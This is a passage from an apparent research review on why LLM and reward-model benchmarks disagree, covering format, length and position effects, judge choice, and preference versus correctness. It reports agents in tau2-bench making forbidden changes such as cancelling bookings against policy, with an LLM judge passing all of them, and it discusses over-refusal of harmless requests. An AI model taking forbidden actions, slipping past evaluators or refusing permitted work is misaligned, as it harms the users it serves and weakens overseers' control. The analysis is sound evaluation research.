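The closest existing application of Campbell and Fiske's theory is a study by Desai and colleagues. They ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks. Seventeen of the benchmarks test four capabilities, including reasoning and knowledge. The other 39 test seven aspects of safety, including social bias and the refusal of harmful requests. They assigned each benchmark to one of these eleven concepts according to what its makers said it measured, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models.

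The study excluded eight benchmarks before the main analysis. On four of them, the best model scored barely higher than the median model. The other four give credit only when a free-text answer matches the reference exactly, and their rankings seemed to depend on which models followed the expected output format.

Among the remaining 48 benchmarks, pairs of capability benchmarks for the same concept had an average correlation 0.29 higher than pairs of safety benchmarks for the same concept. But once the researchers excluded summarisation, capability benchmarks for different concepts agreed just as closely as those for the same concept. Tests of reasoning and tests of knowledge therefore agree with each other but don't distinguish the two concepts, perhaps because both depend on one general capability.

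Desai and colleagues repeated the comparison with answers to individual items. For each pair of benchmarks, they used a simpler item response model than Land and Bikel's, with only an ability for each reward model and a difficulty for each item. They fitted it once with a single ability per reward model for both benchmarks, and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They held back a fifth of the answers and measured how well each fit predicted them. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that a fit gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher predicted chance of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. If separate abilities barely raise the AUC, one ability describes both benchmarks about as well as two.

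| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Same safety concept (average over all of them) | 0.032 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Allowing for separate abilities helps slightly more with two reasoning benchmarks than with a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark, so the item-level test supports the distinction between reasoning and knowledge no more than the rankings did.

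Refusal and over-refusal are the clearest case of two concepts with diverging scores. Over-refusal benchmarks contain harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, and a model loses points if it refuses them. Models that score well on refusal tend to score badly on over-refusal, with an average correlation of −0.42. A single tendency to refuse would raise one score and lower the other, so the negative correlation doesn't prove that there are two separate abilities. The fit with one shared ability cannot represent such a tendency.

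The researchers also tested whether some benchmarks are mislabelled. Their relabelling statistic is a benchmark's average correlation with the tests of a rival concept, ignoring signs, minus its average correlation with the other tests of its own concept. With reasoning as the rival, BBQ, a test of social bias, scored 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23. One BBQ item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model, so mislabelling it matters in practice. As a control, the researchers applied the test to OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, and its statistic was between −0.62 and −0.52 for every rival capability they tried.

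### Format against concept

Desai and colleagues found their most direct evidence of method effects in the bias benchmarks, several of which have one version about gender and another about race. If these tests measured gender bias and racial bias, two different gender tests should agree more than the gender and race versions of one test. Instead, the two versions of one test agreed more, with correlations that were 0.72 higher on average. The bias benchmarks therefore fail Campbell and Fiske's third criterion.

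A second analysis covered benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. The researchers regressed the correlation between each pair of benchmarks on whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a score format. The formats were multiple choice, free answers marked by exact match, and free answers marked by a judge model. The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When the researchers reduced the formats to two, judge-marked and all others, the coefficients were 0.526 for format and −0.058 for concept. The gap between the format and concept coefficients was wider for models released from October 2024 onwards than for older ones, and it hardly changed when a different judge marked four of the benchmarks.

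The regression is weaker evidence than it appears, because format and concept nearly coincide in it. All the judge-marked benchmarks test refusal, and all but one of the refusal benchmarks use a judge, so the coefficient for format may include similarity that comes from refusal itself. The exception is the multiple-choice version of SG-Bench. It ranks the models more like other multiple-choice tests do than like other refusal tests do, as a method effect would predict, but it is only one benchmark. Separate abilities also predicted the answers to individual items in it and in two reasoning tests clearly better than a single shared ability did.

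The 56 benchmarks test language models that write answers, not reward models, and use judge models only to mark the answers. The coefficients therefore don't measure the size of method effects in RewardBench or JudgeBench. The same procedures can still be applied to reward model benchmarks. The relabelling statistic, for example, needs only a table of correlations, so it can be calculated from the table for 24 reward models from many developers. The human-preference half of PPE correlates at 0.29 on average with the five correctness-style benchmarks and at 0.68 with RMB, the only other preference benchmark. Its statistic is −0.39, so the preference label fits. JudgeBench correlates at 0.39 on average with the two preference benchmarks and at 0.46 with the other correctness-style ones. Its statistic is −0.07, which gives very little support to its correctness label.

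### Length and style

RM-Bench, with its nine pairings of right and wrong answers, comes closer than any other reward model benchmark to a crossed design. Liu and colleagues published the full set of results for one reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, on chat prompts:

| Right answer | Concise wrong answer | Detailed wrong answer | Detailed and formatted wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 83.6% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
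| Detailed | 99.5% | 66.1% | 49.7% |
| Detailed and formatted | 100% | 80.3% | 66.7% |

When both answers are concise, the reward model picks the right one 83.6% of the time. When only the wrong answer is long, the model almost always picks it. Concise chat answers in RM-Bench average 40 tokens, and detailed ones average about 400.

Easy accuracy is the average of the three cells below the diagonal, where the right answer has the more elaborate style. Normal accuracy is the average of the diagonal, and hard accuracy is the average of the three cells above it. For FsfairX they are 93%, 72% and 19%. Wrong labels cannot account for the low hard accuracy. Land and Bikel flagged the labels of 32% of the hard chat comparisons. Even if all of those labels were wrong and FsfairX disagreed with every one, it would have been right on only 27% of the rest, far below chance.

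Over all four domains of RM-Bench (chat, maths, code and safety), the pattern is milder but still strong.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| BTRM Qwen2 7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

Skywork's model had the highest average of the nearly 40 that Liu and colleagues tested, but its hard accuracy, meaning its accuracy when the wrong answer is the more elaborate one, was still below the 50% expected from guessing. SOLAR is unusual in doing best on these hard comparisons, which suggests that it favors plain answers. High hard accuracy can therefore come from a bias toward plain answers as well as from resistance to style.

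Liu and colleagues list the 20 reward models with the highest averages, and across these the rank correlation between easy and hard accuracy is −0.81. The prompts and the facts are the same in both sets of comparisons, so differences in knowledge or subject cannot explain the reversal. A rough model can. Let $a$ be a reward model's ability to spot the error and $b$ its taste for elaborate answers, and suppose that the two are unrelated. Easy accuracy then rises with $a + b$ and hard accuracy with $a - b$, and the correlation between them is

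$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(a) - \mathrm{Var}(b)}{\mathrm{Var}(a) + \mathrm{Var}(b)}$$

A correlation of −0.8 would mean that style preference varies nine times as much as ability among these models. The true ratio is probably lower. A reward model with low easy accuracy needs high hard accuracy to get into the top 20, and this selection exaggerates the negative correlation. Removing SOLAR also weakens Pearson's correlation from −0.82 to −0.68. Even so, two benchmarks that paired styles in opposite ways would rank these 20 reward models in close to reverse order.

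Style may also explain an odd result among the 24 outside reward models. RM-Bench correlates with RewardBench at only 0.35, although it takes many of its prompts from RewardBench and also uses pairs of responses. RewardBench 2, which has mostly new prompts and uses sets of four responses, correlates with RewardBench at 0.90. The number of responses and the choice of prompts evidently matter less here than what the responses are like. RM-Bench's hard comparisons penalise models that prefer elaborate answers, while much of RewardBench does not. Wrong labels in RM-Bench, or developers tuning their models to RewardBench, could also have contributed to the low correlation.

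Evidence that judge models are biased by length depends on how researchers test for it. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two MT-Bench answers with the judge's verdict and got less than 0.011 for all 21 judges. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, instead added a fixed, harmless padding text to responses in LLMBar. Their measure of verbosity bias was 0.547 for the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. The two studies tested different judges, but their methods also differ. Padding changes only the length of a response, while two MT-Bench answers of different lengths also differ in content, which can hide a length preference. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports style bias between 0.10 and 0.76 before any correction. It also reports that verbosity bias differs between model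 families, so a correction tuned on one developer's judges may not work on another's.

### Who wrote the responses

Judge models tend to favour their own text, and Malik and colleagues tested whether reward models inherit this preference from the language models they are built on. They collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models, scored them all with reward models based on Tulu, Llama and Qwen, and converted the scores to ranks within each prompt. Reward models built on each base model ranked text from that model or its relatives higher than the other reward models did. The preference was slight but statistically significant, and it remained when the researchers compared only reward models with the same training data.

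A reward model's preference for text from a particular model can distort a benchmark only if different models wrote the right and wrong responses. GPT-4o wrote both responses to most RM-Bench prompts, so any preference for its text cancels out. The exception is RM-Bench's harmful replies, which were written by an uncensored Llama model, while GPT-4o wrote the refusals that should score higher. Reward models built on Llama may be at a small disadvantage on those prompts. Malik and colleagues used responses from 20 models in RewardBench 2, partly to avoid favouring any one model family. For its instruction-following items, they took all four responses to a prompt from the same model, so that a reward model could not succeed by picking the response from the generally better model.

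RewardBench 2 also tested whether the origin of the errors matters. For its factuality items, it collected mistakes that models made on their own and mistakes that they made because of a hidden instruction. The natural errors were harder for reward models. But the different versions of the test ranked the reward models similarly, with correlations above 0.85, whether the errors were natural, induced or mixed and whether one model or several had written the four responses. The origin of the errors therefore seems to affect the difficulty of a test more than the ranking of the models. The check covers only factual errors, and a wide range of quality among the sampled reward models would have raised the correlations.

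### Order and form of the verdict

Norman and colleagues gave their judges each MT-Bench pair in both orders. A judge with no position bias would pick the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro differed from that rate by 0.002 and Qwen 3 8B by 0.192, which means Qwen favoured one position in about 69% of its verdicts. Bias also varied between models from the same developer, as Gemini 2.5 Flash differed by 0.125.

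Their tables make it possible to test whether position bias causes the disagreement between benchmarks. It lowers some judges' scores but explains almost none of the disagreement. Partial correlation estimates how closely two rankings would agree among judges with equal bias. Adjusting for bias this way changes the correlation between MT-Bench and JudgeBench only from 0.50 to 0.52, and the correlation between JudgeBench and RewardBench from 0.89 to 0.85. Judges with less bias do rank higher on JudgeBench (a correlation of 0.61) and RewardBench (0.50), but hardly any higher on MT-Bench (0.15). The less biased judges probably do better on JudgeBench and RewardBench because they are more capable.

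The form of the verdict also varies. Malik and colleagues tested judges on RewardBench 2 by having them choose the best of four responses and, separately, rate each response from 1 to 10. Judges often gave several responses the same rating, and ties at the top earned partial credit, such as half a point for a two-way tie. The researchers report whichever method gave a judge the higher score. This is fair to developers who can choose the better prompt, but the judges' scores then come from two different tests, and each judge gets two attempts where an ordinary reward model gets one.

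### Replacing the judge

When a model labels a benchmark, as GPT-4 did for RMB, the choice of model becomes part of the method. For the factuality items of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort responses into accurate and inaccurate, then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet pick the most accurate response in each set of four. The two models disagreed on about 30% of the items. Malik and colleagues discarded these items, which a benchmark labelled by either model alone would have kept.

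Yang and colleagues kept the responses in four datasets fixed and changed only the judge. No judge was best on every dataset. GLM-5.1 led on LLMBar with 90.0% accuracy, MiniMax-M2.7 on the preference dataset PandaLM with 85.7%, and mimo-v2-pro on a sample from Chatbot Arena with 74.2%. A larger judge was not always more accurate either. Going from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the accuracy of Qwen3 judges on LLMBar from 46.3% to 67.8%, but their accuracy on PandaLM barely changed, from 77.9% to 76.9%.

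Stronger judges were also less sensitive to the order of the two responses. Swapping them changed 32% of the smallest judge's verdicts on LLMBar and 12% to 15% of the MiniMax models' verdicts. Taking the majority of five votes raised the smallest judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the judge mostly repeated its mistakes.

Details of the prompt also affect how models rank as judges. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, combined ten models with three levels of prompt detail and four rating scales, and had the 120 resulting judges rate sentences for sentiment and toxicity. GLM-5.3 agreed best with human toxicity ratings under four of the twelve combinations of prompt and scale, and came ninth of ten under two others. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the top three for sentiment on seven-point scales and between eighth and tenth on a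 scale from 0 to 100.

A small change was enough to cause these reversals, because the judges' mean ratings were on average only 0.11 points from the human mean on a seven-point scale. In a second task, judges were given a question and a correct answer, and decided whether another model's answer was right. Their average accuracy was 96.5% and hardly depended on the prompt, but the type of error did. With a short prompt, 81% of the judges' errors came from accepting a wrong answer, compared with 52% under the most detailed prompt. Two judges with the same accuracy can therefore produce labels that err in opposite directions, and a lenient reward model would look better against one set of labels than against the other.

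*CyclicJudge* (2026) analyzes language models' scores on MT-Bench and finds that differences in generosity between judges account for more than 94% of the variance in the benchmark result at the default setting. These differences matter mainly when comparing scores from different judges, because a judge that adds half a point to every model's score leaves the models' order unchanged.

### Criteria that merge into one

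If one judge assigns all of a benchmark's subscores, they may reflect a single impression rather than separate traits, as the schoolchildren's ratings of one another did in Campbell and Fiske's example. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, looked for this effect in Arena-Hard Auto, which ranks language models by a judge's verdicts on 500 difficult user queries. They had four judge models rate answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict.

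The language models ranked almost identically on most of the criteria, with correlations above 0.93. Scoring each criterion in a separate prompt changed the scores greatly but not the order of the models, so the similar rankings were not simply due to judges copying one rating to the next within a single reply.

Scores on different criteria can be highly correlated even if the judges did not confuse the criteria, because strong language models tend to write answers that are more correct, more complete and better presented. To separate this real association from the effect of a judge's general impression, researchers would need answers that are good on one criterion and bad on another, like the well-formatted wrong answers in RM-Bench.

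Feuer and colleagues also tested how well the five ratings predicted the overall verdict, first using a weighted sum and then adding squares and products of the ratings. The ratings left 26% of the variance unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 52% for QwQ-32B with reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, the figure was 71% with reasoning and up to 90% without. In most cases, then, much of the variation in the verdicts came from unstated criteria or chance.

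The published ranking hides this because Arena-Hard Auto converts the verdicts into chess-style ratings, and the five criteria explain 99.8% of the variance in those ratings. Some of the rise in explained variance is harmless, because averaging over hundreds of queries removes random error. But averaging would also hide a consistent unstated preference that correlates with the criteria. The four judges are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may follow a list of criteria more faithfully.

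### When the method is part of the task

Some effects of style, length and format on benchmark results reflect real differences in how good reward models are. A reward model in use has to score answers of different lengths and formats, and a policy in training will drift towards whatever style gets a higher score. A reward model that recognises the better of two equally long answers but always scores a padded answer above a better, shorter one is a bad reward model. On this view, RM-Bench's hard comparisons measure a part of the ability that benchmarks with matched styles leave out.

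Liu and colleagues offer some evidence for this view. They compared policies trained on four reward models that differed only in their preference data, looking at each policy's results on Arena-Hard Auto with and without a statistical adjustment for length and formatting. The higher a reward model's hard accuracy on chat prompts, the less its policy's result depended on style. Four reward models are too few to establish the relation firmly, but one would expect it if resistance to style carries over from the benchmark to training.

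The same defence doesn't work for every feature. The order of two responses is unrelated to their quality, and a developer can cancel its effect by running the judge in both orders. A preference for the base model's text matters when a benchmark mixes responses from different authors, but much less in best-of-N selection, where all N responses come from the same policy. Style, however, varies between responses in actual use, and no simple procedure removes its effect.

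Even where style belongs to the task, a benchmark's designers have to decide how much of it to include. RM-Bench gives equal weight to easy, normal and hard comparisons, but nothing suggests that real policies produce them in equal numbers. If half the comparisons were hard, a third normal and a sixth easy, SOLAR would score 66.8, Nemotron 65.4 and Skywork 63.0. SOLAR would then rise from 14th on the published average to first of the 20 models.

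## Disagreement because benchmarks test different abilities

Benchmarks may also rank reward models differently because they test different abilities and few reward models are good at every one. The most obvious candidates for separate abilities are agreeing with human preferences and telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Preference and correctness

Correctness labels and preference labels can favour different responses to the same prompt. Suppose a user asks what a shirt cost before a 20% discount if it costs $80 now. One response is just "$100", which is right because 20% off $100 leaves $80. The other praises the question and explains in three steps that the user should add 20% to $80, which gives $96. A correctness label will always favour the first response. For a preference label, a voter who checks the sum will choose it too, but one in a hurry may choose the second because it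 looks more helpful.

Frick and colleagues built the correctness half of PPE on the assumption that experts would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. If all voters were experts with time to check, their votes would match the correctness labels on every pair with one right answer. But visitors to a public website often lack the knowledge or patience to check, so their votes can differ from those labels.

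Favouring longer responses helps a reward model on PPE's human votes but hurts it on the correctness pairs. A baseline that favours the longer response agrees with 59.8% of the human votes, slightly more than Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a reward model with 340 billion parameters. The same baseline is right on only 46% of the correctness pairs, and on only 31% of the programming pairs.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared the choices of people and four reward models when one response had an added flaw. The reward models favoured jargon and vague statements more than people did, which would lower their scores on both preference and correctness benchmarks. But they favoured agreeable answers about as much as people did, so that bias would mainly lower their scores on correctness benchmarks, when the agreeable answer is wrong.

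People can also prefer one text over another when both are correct. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) presents 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. The texts in each pair are both accurate and similar in length, but people preferred one. Standard reward models scored close to chance, while generative reward models that reason before they choose reached 81.8%. This suggests that standard reward models rely heavily on correctness and length to predict preferences in ordinary chat. However, the benchmark covers only creative writing, and results varied greatly between genres.

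### Do reward models specialise?

Land and Bikel also used their item response analysis to look for specialisation. They kept the estimated properties of the items fixed, re-estimated each model's ability on each of 32 groups of items, and subtracted that model's average. The six reward models in the study tended to be above their own average on benchmarks for judges and reward models, especially RewardBench 2 and the safety part of RM-Bench. They were below it on multiple-choice versions of two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH.

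The typical deviation was 0.2 to 0.5 on a scale where the standard deviation across all 114 models is 1. If abilities follow a bell curve, an average reward model that gains 0.3 on one kind of benchmark and loses 0.3 on the other would rank about 44th on the first and 71st on the second. The effect is modest but can reorder models of similar ability.

In the abstract, Land and Bikel describe this as specialisation in "stylistic preference over factual knowledge". This overstates the result, because many of the "preference" items, including those in JudgeBench and in the mathematics and code parts of RM-Bench, have correctness labels. The two groups of benchmarks differ more consistently in format. In one, models judge which full response is better, and in the other, they answer a question. The generative models also wrote a justification with each choice, which may have helped them with mathematics,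 while a standard reward model can only score the options. In the body of the paper, Land and Bikel use the more cautious phrase "format-specific specialization".

Comparing scores within one subject would be more informative. RM-Bench and the multiple-choice test both draw on the MATH dataset. If reward models did well on RM-Bench's mathematics pairs but badly on the multiple-choice version, the format would be the more likely cause of the low scores. If they did badly on both, they would probably lack mathematical knowledge.

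### Label and response source in PPE

One team built both halves of PPE and scored the same reward models on them, which should help separate preference from correctness, but the halves differ in more than their labels. Each pair in the preference half comes from two different models, while all the responses to a prompt in the correctness half come from one. A reward model that recognises the style of stronger models would have an advantage only on the preference half. MT-Bench and JudgeBench differ in the same way.

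Both comparisons therefore confound the ability tested with the method of testing it. A high correlation would not prove that two benchmarks test the same ability either. The two halves of PPE correlate at 0.93 across the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, but three of those models were trained on reversed preferences, which could inflate the correlation.

PPE's results can form a small multitrait-multimethod matrix, with subjects as the traits and the benchmark's two halves as the methods. One half measures agreement with human votes, which Frick and colleagues report separately for prompts about mathematics, code and following instructions. The other half measures correctness and has a matching test for each subject: MATH, MBPP-Plus and IFEval. Nine reward models have scores on all six measures, and the average rank correlations between the measures are as follows.

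| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Different subjects, both with human votes | 0.84 |
| Different subjects, both with correctness checks | −0.06 |
| Same subject, votes against checks | 0.34 |
| Different subjects, votes against checks | 0.34 |

On average, agreement with votes on one subject's prompts predicts accuracy on that subject and on other subjects equally well. Without code, where the length rule does very badly, the averages are 0.44 for the same subject and 0.43 for different ones. If both halves measured an ability to judge mathematics, agreement with votes on mathematics prompts should predict accuracy on MATH better than it predicts accuracy on code or instructions.

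The votes seem to favour much the same quality in every subject, although prompts that belong to several categories inflate the 0.84. The correctness tests hardly agree with one another, so "telling right answers from wrong ones" may cover several skills. MBPP-Plus could also differ from the others because it penalises a preference for long answers. All these figures are rough because they come from only nine reward models, and we still can't tell from the matrix whether its halves differ because of the labels or the responses.

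A crossed design could test whether reward model rankings depend more on the type of label or on the source of the responses. Researchers would take questions with checkable answers and collect some response pairs from a single model and others from two different models. They would label every pair by both human vote and automatic check, then score the same reward models on all four combinations. If the rankings depended mainly on the label, preference and correctness would be separate traits. If they depended mainly on the source of the responses, much of the apparent difference would be a method effect, caused by how the pairs were collected. PPE already has some of the material, since 2,564 of its prompts with human votes involve mathematics and researchers could check many of those answers.

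Pairs on which votes and checks conflict are the only ones that can separate the two traits. Let $q$ be their share of all pairs, $a$ a reward model's accuracy on the pairs where the labels agree, and $c$ how often it picks the right answer when they conflict. Its two scores are then

$$A_{\text{correctness}} = (1-q)a + qc, \qquad A_{\text{preference}} = (1-q)a + q(1-c)$$

Suppose the correct answer and the preferred answer differ in a quarter of the pairs, and two reward models both get 90% of the other pairs right. The first model picks the correct answer in 80% of the conflicting pairs, so it scores 87.5% on correctness and 72.5% on preference. The second picks it in 30% of them, so it scores 75% on correctness and 85% on preference. The two scores rank the models in opposite orders, even though the models are equally accurate on three quarters of the pairs. Reporting $c$, the share of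 conflicting pairs in which a model picks the correct answer, would show the difference more clearly than either total.

### Checking instructions

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu et al., 2026) tests whether judge models and reward models detect when a response ignores part of what the prompt asked for. It has 842 instructions with an average of more than five requirements each, such as a word limit or a tone. All responses to an instruction come from the same language model, which limits differences in style. One response counts as better than another only if it meets every requirement that the other meets and at least one more.

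Wen and colleagues measured how well each model ranked the responses by Kendall's correlation.

| Model | Overall verdict | With a checklist of requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | not tested | 0.755 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.513 | 0.572 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.270 | 0.422 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.133 | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 0.124 | not tested |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.054 | 0.238 |

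A correlation of 0.133 means the best dedicated reward model ordered about 57% of the pairs correctly. The comparison with people overstates the gap, because the annotators worked through checklists and the reward models had none. But Gemini-3-Flash, which also had no checklist for its overall verdicts, ordered about 76% of the pairs correctly.

Low scores don't prove that checking instructions is a separate ability, because a harder test of the same ability would lower them too. A change in the order of the models would be evidence of a separate ability, but there is little sign of one at the top. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads both the dedicated reward models here and the published RewardBench 2 ranking. Older general models such as Llama 3.3 70B did even worse than the leading reward models, so the age and strength of the underlying language model may explain much of the gap. Still,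 the results show that a high score on RewardBench 2 doesn't guarantee that a reward model can check detailed instructions.

### Fitting a response to a particular person

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) makes the best response depend on what the user wants, whereas most benchmarks fix one better response for each prompt. Language models wrote four responses to each task, varying features such as formality, length and technical detail. For each response, a language model then wrote a new prompt that made it the most suitable of the four. In one case, a terse, formal response suits a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, while a longer, casual one suits a request for help with a safety workshop for teenagers.

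Each response is the right choice under one prompt and a wrong one under three others. A reward model that always ranked the four responses in the same order, whatever the prompt, would get exactly 50% of the pairs right and pick the best of four 25% of the time. A model therefore gains no advantage from judging general quality or favoring a fixed style. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored highest on pairs, at 69.97%. With four responses, the general model Qwen3-235B scored highest, at 49.27%, followed closely by Skywork's model at 49.16%.

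The two models differed much more in how they handled rewording. Skywork's model gave the same complete ranking under three versions of a prompt in 58% of cases, while Qwen3-235B did so in only 16%. This gap is partly due to the verdict format. Zhou and Li found that a general model's rankings were especially unstable when it ranked all four responses at once, and the same Qwen model was consistent in 40% of cases when it rated each response separately.

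RMGAP has two limits as evidence about personal preference. Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses. Each prompt also describes what the user wants, so the benchmark tests whether a reward model can apply a stated preference, which overlaps with checking whether a response follows instructions.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions from different users, each with a list of points that mattered to that user. The chosen response covers these points and the rejected one avoids them. In the main results, the reward models didn't receive the user's profile, so they couldn't infer what that person wanted. Even so, the highest accuracy was 75.94%, for Gemini-3-Flash on lifestyle questions.

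Ma and colleagues attribute such scores to overlap between personal wishes and what most people want, and their human ratings support this. On questions about society and culture, raters gave the chosen responses 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30. The difference on the personal points was much larger, 4.93 against 1.49, but a reward model could do well above chance by picking the generally more helpful response. Accuracy without the profile is therefore a poor measure of personalisation. Adding the raw profile lowered accuracy, apparently because reward models can't easily infer what someone wants now from their past questions.

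### Is human preference one trait?

If people want different things, there may be no single trait for a benchmark of "human preference" to measure. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) explains that training with the Bradley-Terry model usually treats disagreement as noise around one true preference. Some researchers instead regard much of this disagreement as a legitimate difference in values and want to model it directly.

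The rate of agreement between people can't decide between these views. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on close to 80% of 300 pairs. Suppose everyone shares one preference but each person chooses wrongly with probability $e$, independently of the others. Two people then agree with probability

$$1 - 2e(1-e)$$

which is 80% if $e$ is about 11%. But the same formula applies if nobody ever makes a mistake and 11% of people have the opposite taste. Asking the same people again would distinguish the two cases. If the disagreement were all noise, people would agree with their own earlier choices only 80% of the time. If it were all taste, they would always repeat them.

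*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart. When they had first called one response only "slightly better", they often didn't prefer the same response the second time. The researchers therefore tested models only on pairs where one response was rated "much better", because people judged these more consistently. So at least some disagreement about close pairs comes from each person's own uncertainty. Ten people are too few to estimate how much, and people may still have stable differences in taste on clearer pairs.

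Whether users disagree with each other or are each undecided affects what a preference benchmark can measure. Suppose 60% of users always want a short answer and 40% always want a detailed one. A reward model with no information about the user can match at most 60% of the votes, and Bradley-Terry training would make it score the short answer about 0.41 higher. Training would produce the same difference if every user were undecided and chose the short answer 60% of the time.

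"Human preference" on a benchmark is therefore best understood as the average choice of a particular group of voters. This average can be stable, and the correlation of 0.84 between subjects in PPE suggests that reward models rank in much the same order across different kinds of prompt. But a different mix of voters could change the order even if the reward models stayed the same. Developers who want to satisfy individual users need a separate test in which the right choice depends on the user, and the reward model must have enough information about that user to identify it.

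### Judging what agents do

The same question arises when a model oversees an agent, a language model that acts through software tools. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 episodes of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers and can change a database. Two people labelled 120 of the episodes for whether the agent handled the task correctly, whether it complied with the company's policy, and whether its decision to change the database or leave it alone was right.

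Im compared these labels with four automatic evaluators. Native scoring, the benchmark's own method, checks the outcome against the correct final database. Two evaluators used GPT-4.1-mini to judge the transcript, one with the policy and one without it. The fourth, the boundary check, compares whether the task required a change with whether the agent made one. The table shows how often each evaluator agreed with the human labels, weighted to represent all 2,160 episodes.

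| Evaluator | Task | Policy | Decision to change data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| Judge without policy | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% |
| Judge with policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% |
| Boundary check | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% |
| Always answering "yes" | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% |

Native scoring tracks the task and the decision to change data best, and the boundary check does nearly as well. The judge is only slightly better than always answering "yes" on either. On policy, no evaluator beats always answering "yes", so there is no evidence that any of them measures compliance.

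The judge's errors were systematic. When run twice, it gave the same verdict on 98.2% of episodes, but it agreed with native scoring on only 56.2%, mostly because it passed episodes that native scoring failed. In 11 of the labelled episodes, the agent made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a booking against policy. The judge passed all 11, whether or not it was given the policy, while native scoring and the boundary check caught them all.

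A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the full transcripts and passed six of the 11. With the policy in its prompt, it failed all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 episodes that the annotators considered correct in every respect. The policy made the judge stricter but no better at telling good episodes from bad ones.

Im concludes that the evaluators measure different properties. They clearly detect different failures, partly because they receive different information. For instance, the boundary check missed 25 episodes in which the agent made a required change but got its content or timing wrong. The evidence that the human labels describe three separate traits is weaker. The four evaluators rank in the same order on the task and on the decision to change data, and the published totals imply that the labels for these two questions match in at least 95 of the 120 episodes.

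Policy compliance looks more distinct but is the hardest to label. After the annotators met to clarify the criterion and judged the episodes again, their chance-corrected agreement on it was still only 0.31, compared with 0.69 for the task. Some of the evaluators' apparent failure on policy may therefore come from the labels. Im suggests breaking the policy into clauses and checking each against the agent's recorded actions, which would give future evaluators a clearer standard.

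## Whether the shared part is general capability

JudgeBench and RewardBench rank the 21 judge models in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.89. But the judges span two years of releases, and newer models tend to be better at mathematics, programming and following instructions. Almost any two hard tests would rank such a group similarly, and even a chess test and a translation test might well correlate. The agreement therefore doesn't show that both benchmarks measure judging.

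### A general factor in three correlations

A general factor is a latent factor that raises scores on every test in a set. Spearman proposed one in 1904 to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis estimates each test's loading on such a factor. If the tests share only that factor, each correlation is the product of two loadings, so the 21 judges give three equations for MT-Bench (M), JudgeBench (J) and RewardBench (R):

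$$\lambda_M\lambda_J = 0.50, \qquad \lambda_M\lambda_R = 0.51, \qquad \lambda_J\lambda_R = 0.89$$

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives $\lambda_M^2 = 0.29$, so MT-Bench has a loading of 0.54. The same steps give 0.93 for JudgeBench and 0.95 for RewardBench. The factor would account for 29% of the variance in MT-Bench scores, 87% in JudgeBench and 91% in RewardBench. The perfect fit isn't evidence for the model, because three equations with three unknowns usually have a solution. Four benchmarks give six correlations but only four loadings, so the model can fail to fit them.

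Researchers use eigenvalues to decide how many factors to keep. The first eigenvalue of a correlation matrix is the largest variance that a weighted sum of the standardised scores can have when the squared weights add up to 1. The second is the largest variance of another such sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. For the three judge benchmarks, the eigenvalues are 2.29, 0.60 and 0.11. They add up to 3, the number of benchmarks, so the first accounts for 76% of the total variance.

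Even unrelated tests have a first eigenvalue above 1, because small samples produce chance correlations. Parallel analysis allows for this in four steps:

1. Generate random scores for 21 imaginary judges on three unrelated tests.
2. Calculate the eigenvalues of their correlation matrix.
3. Repeat this many times, and find the value that each eigenvalue exceeds in only 5% of the runs.
4. Keep a factor only if its real eigenvalue is above that value.

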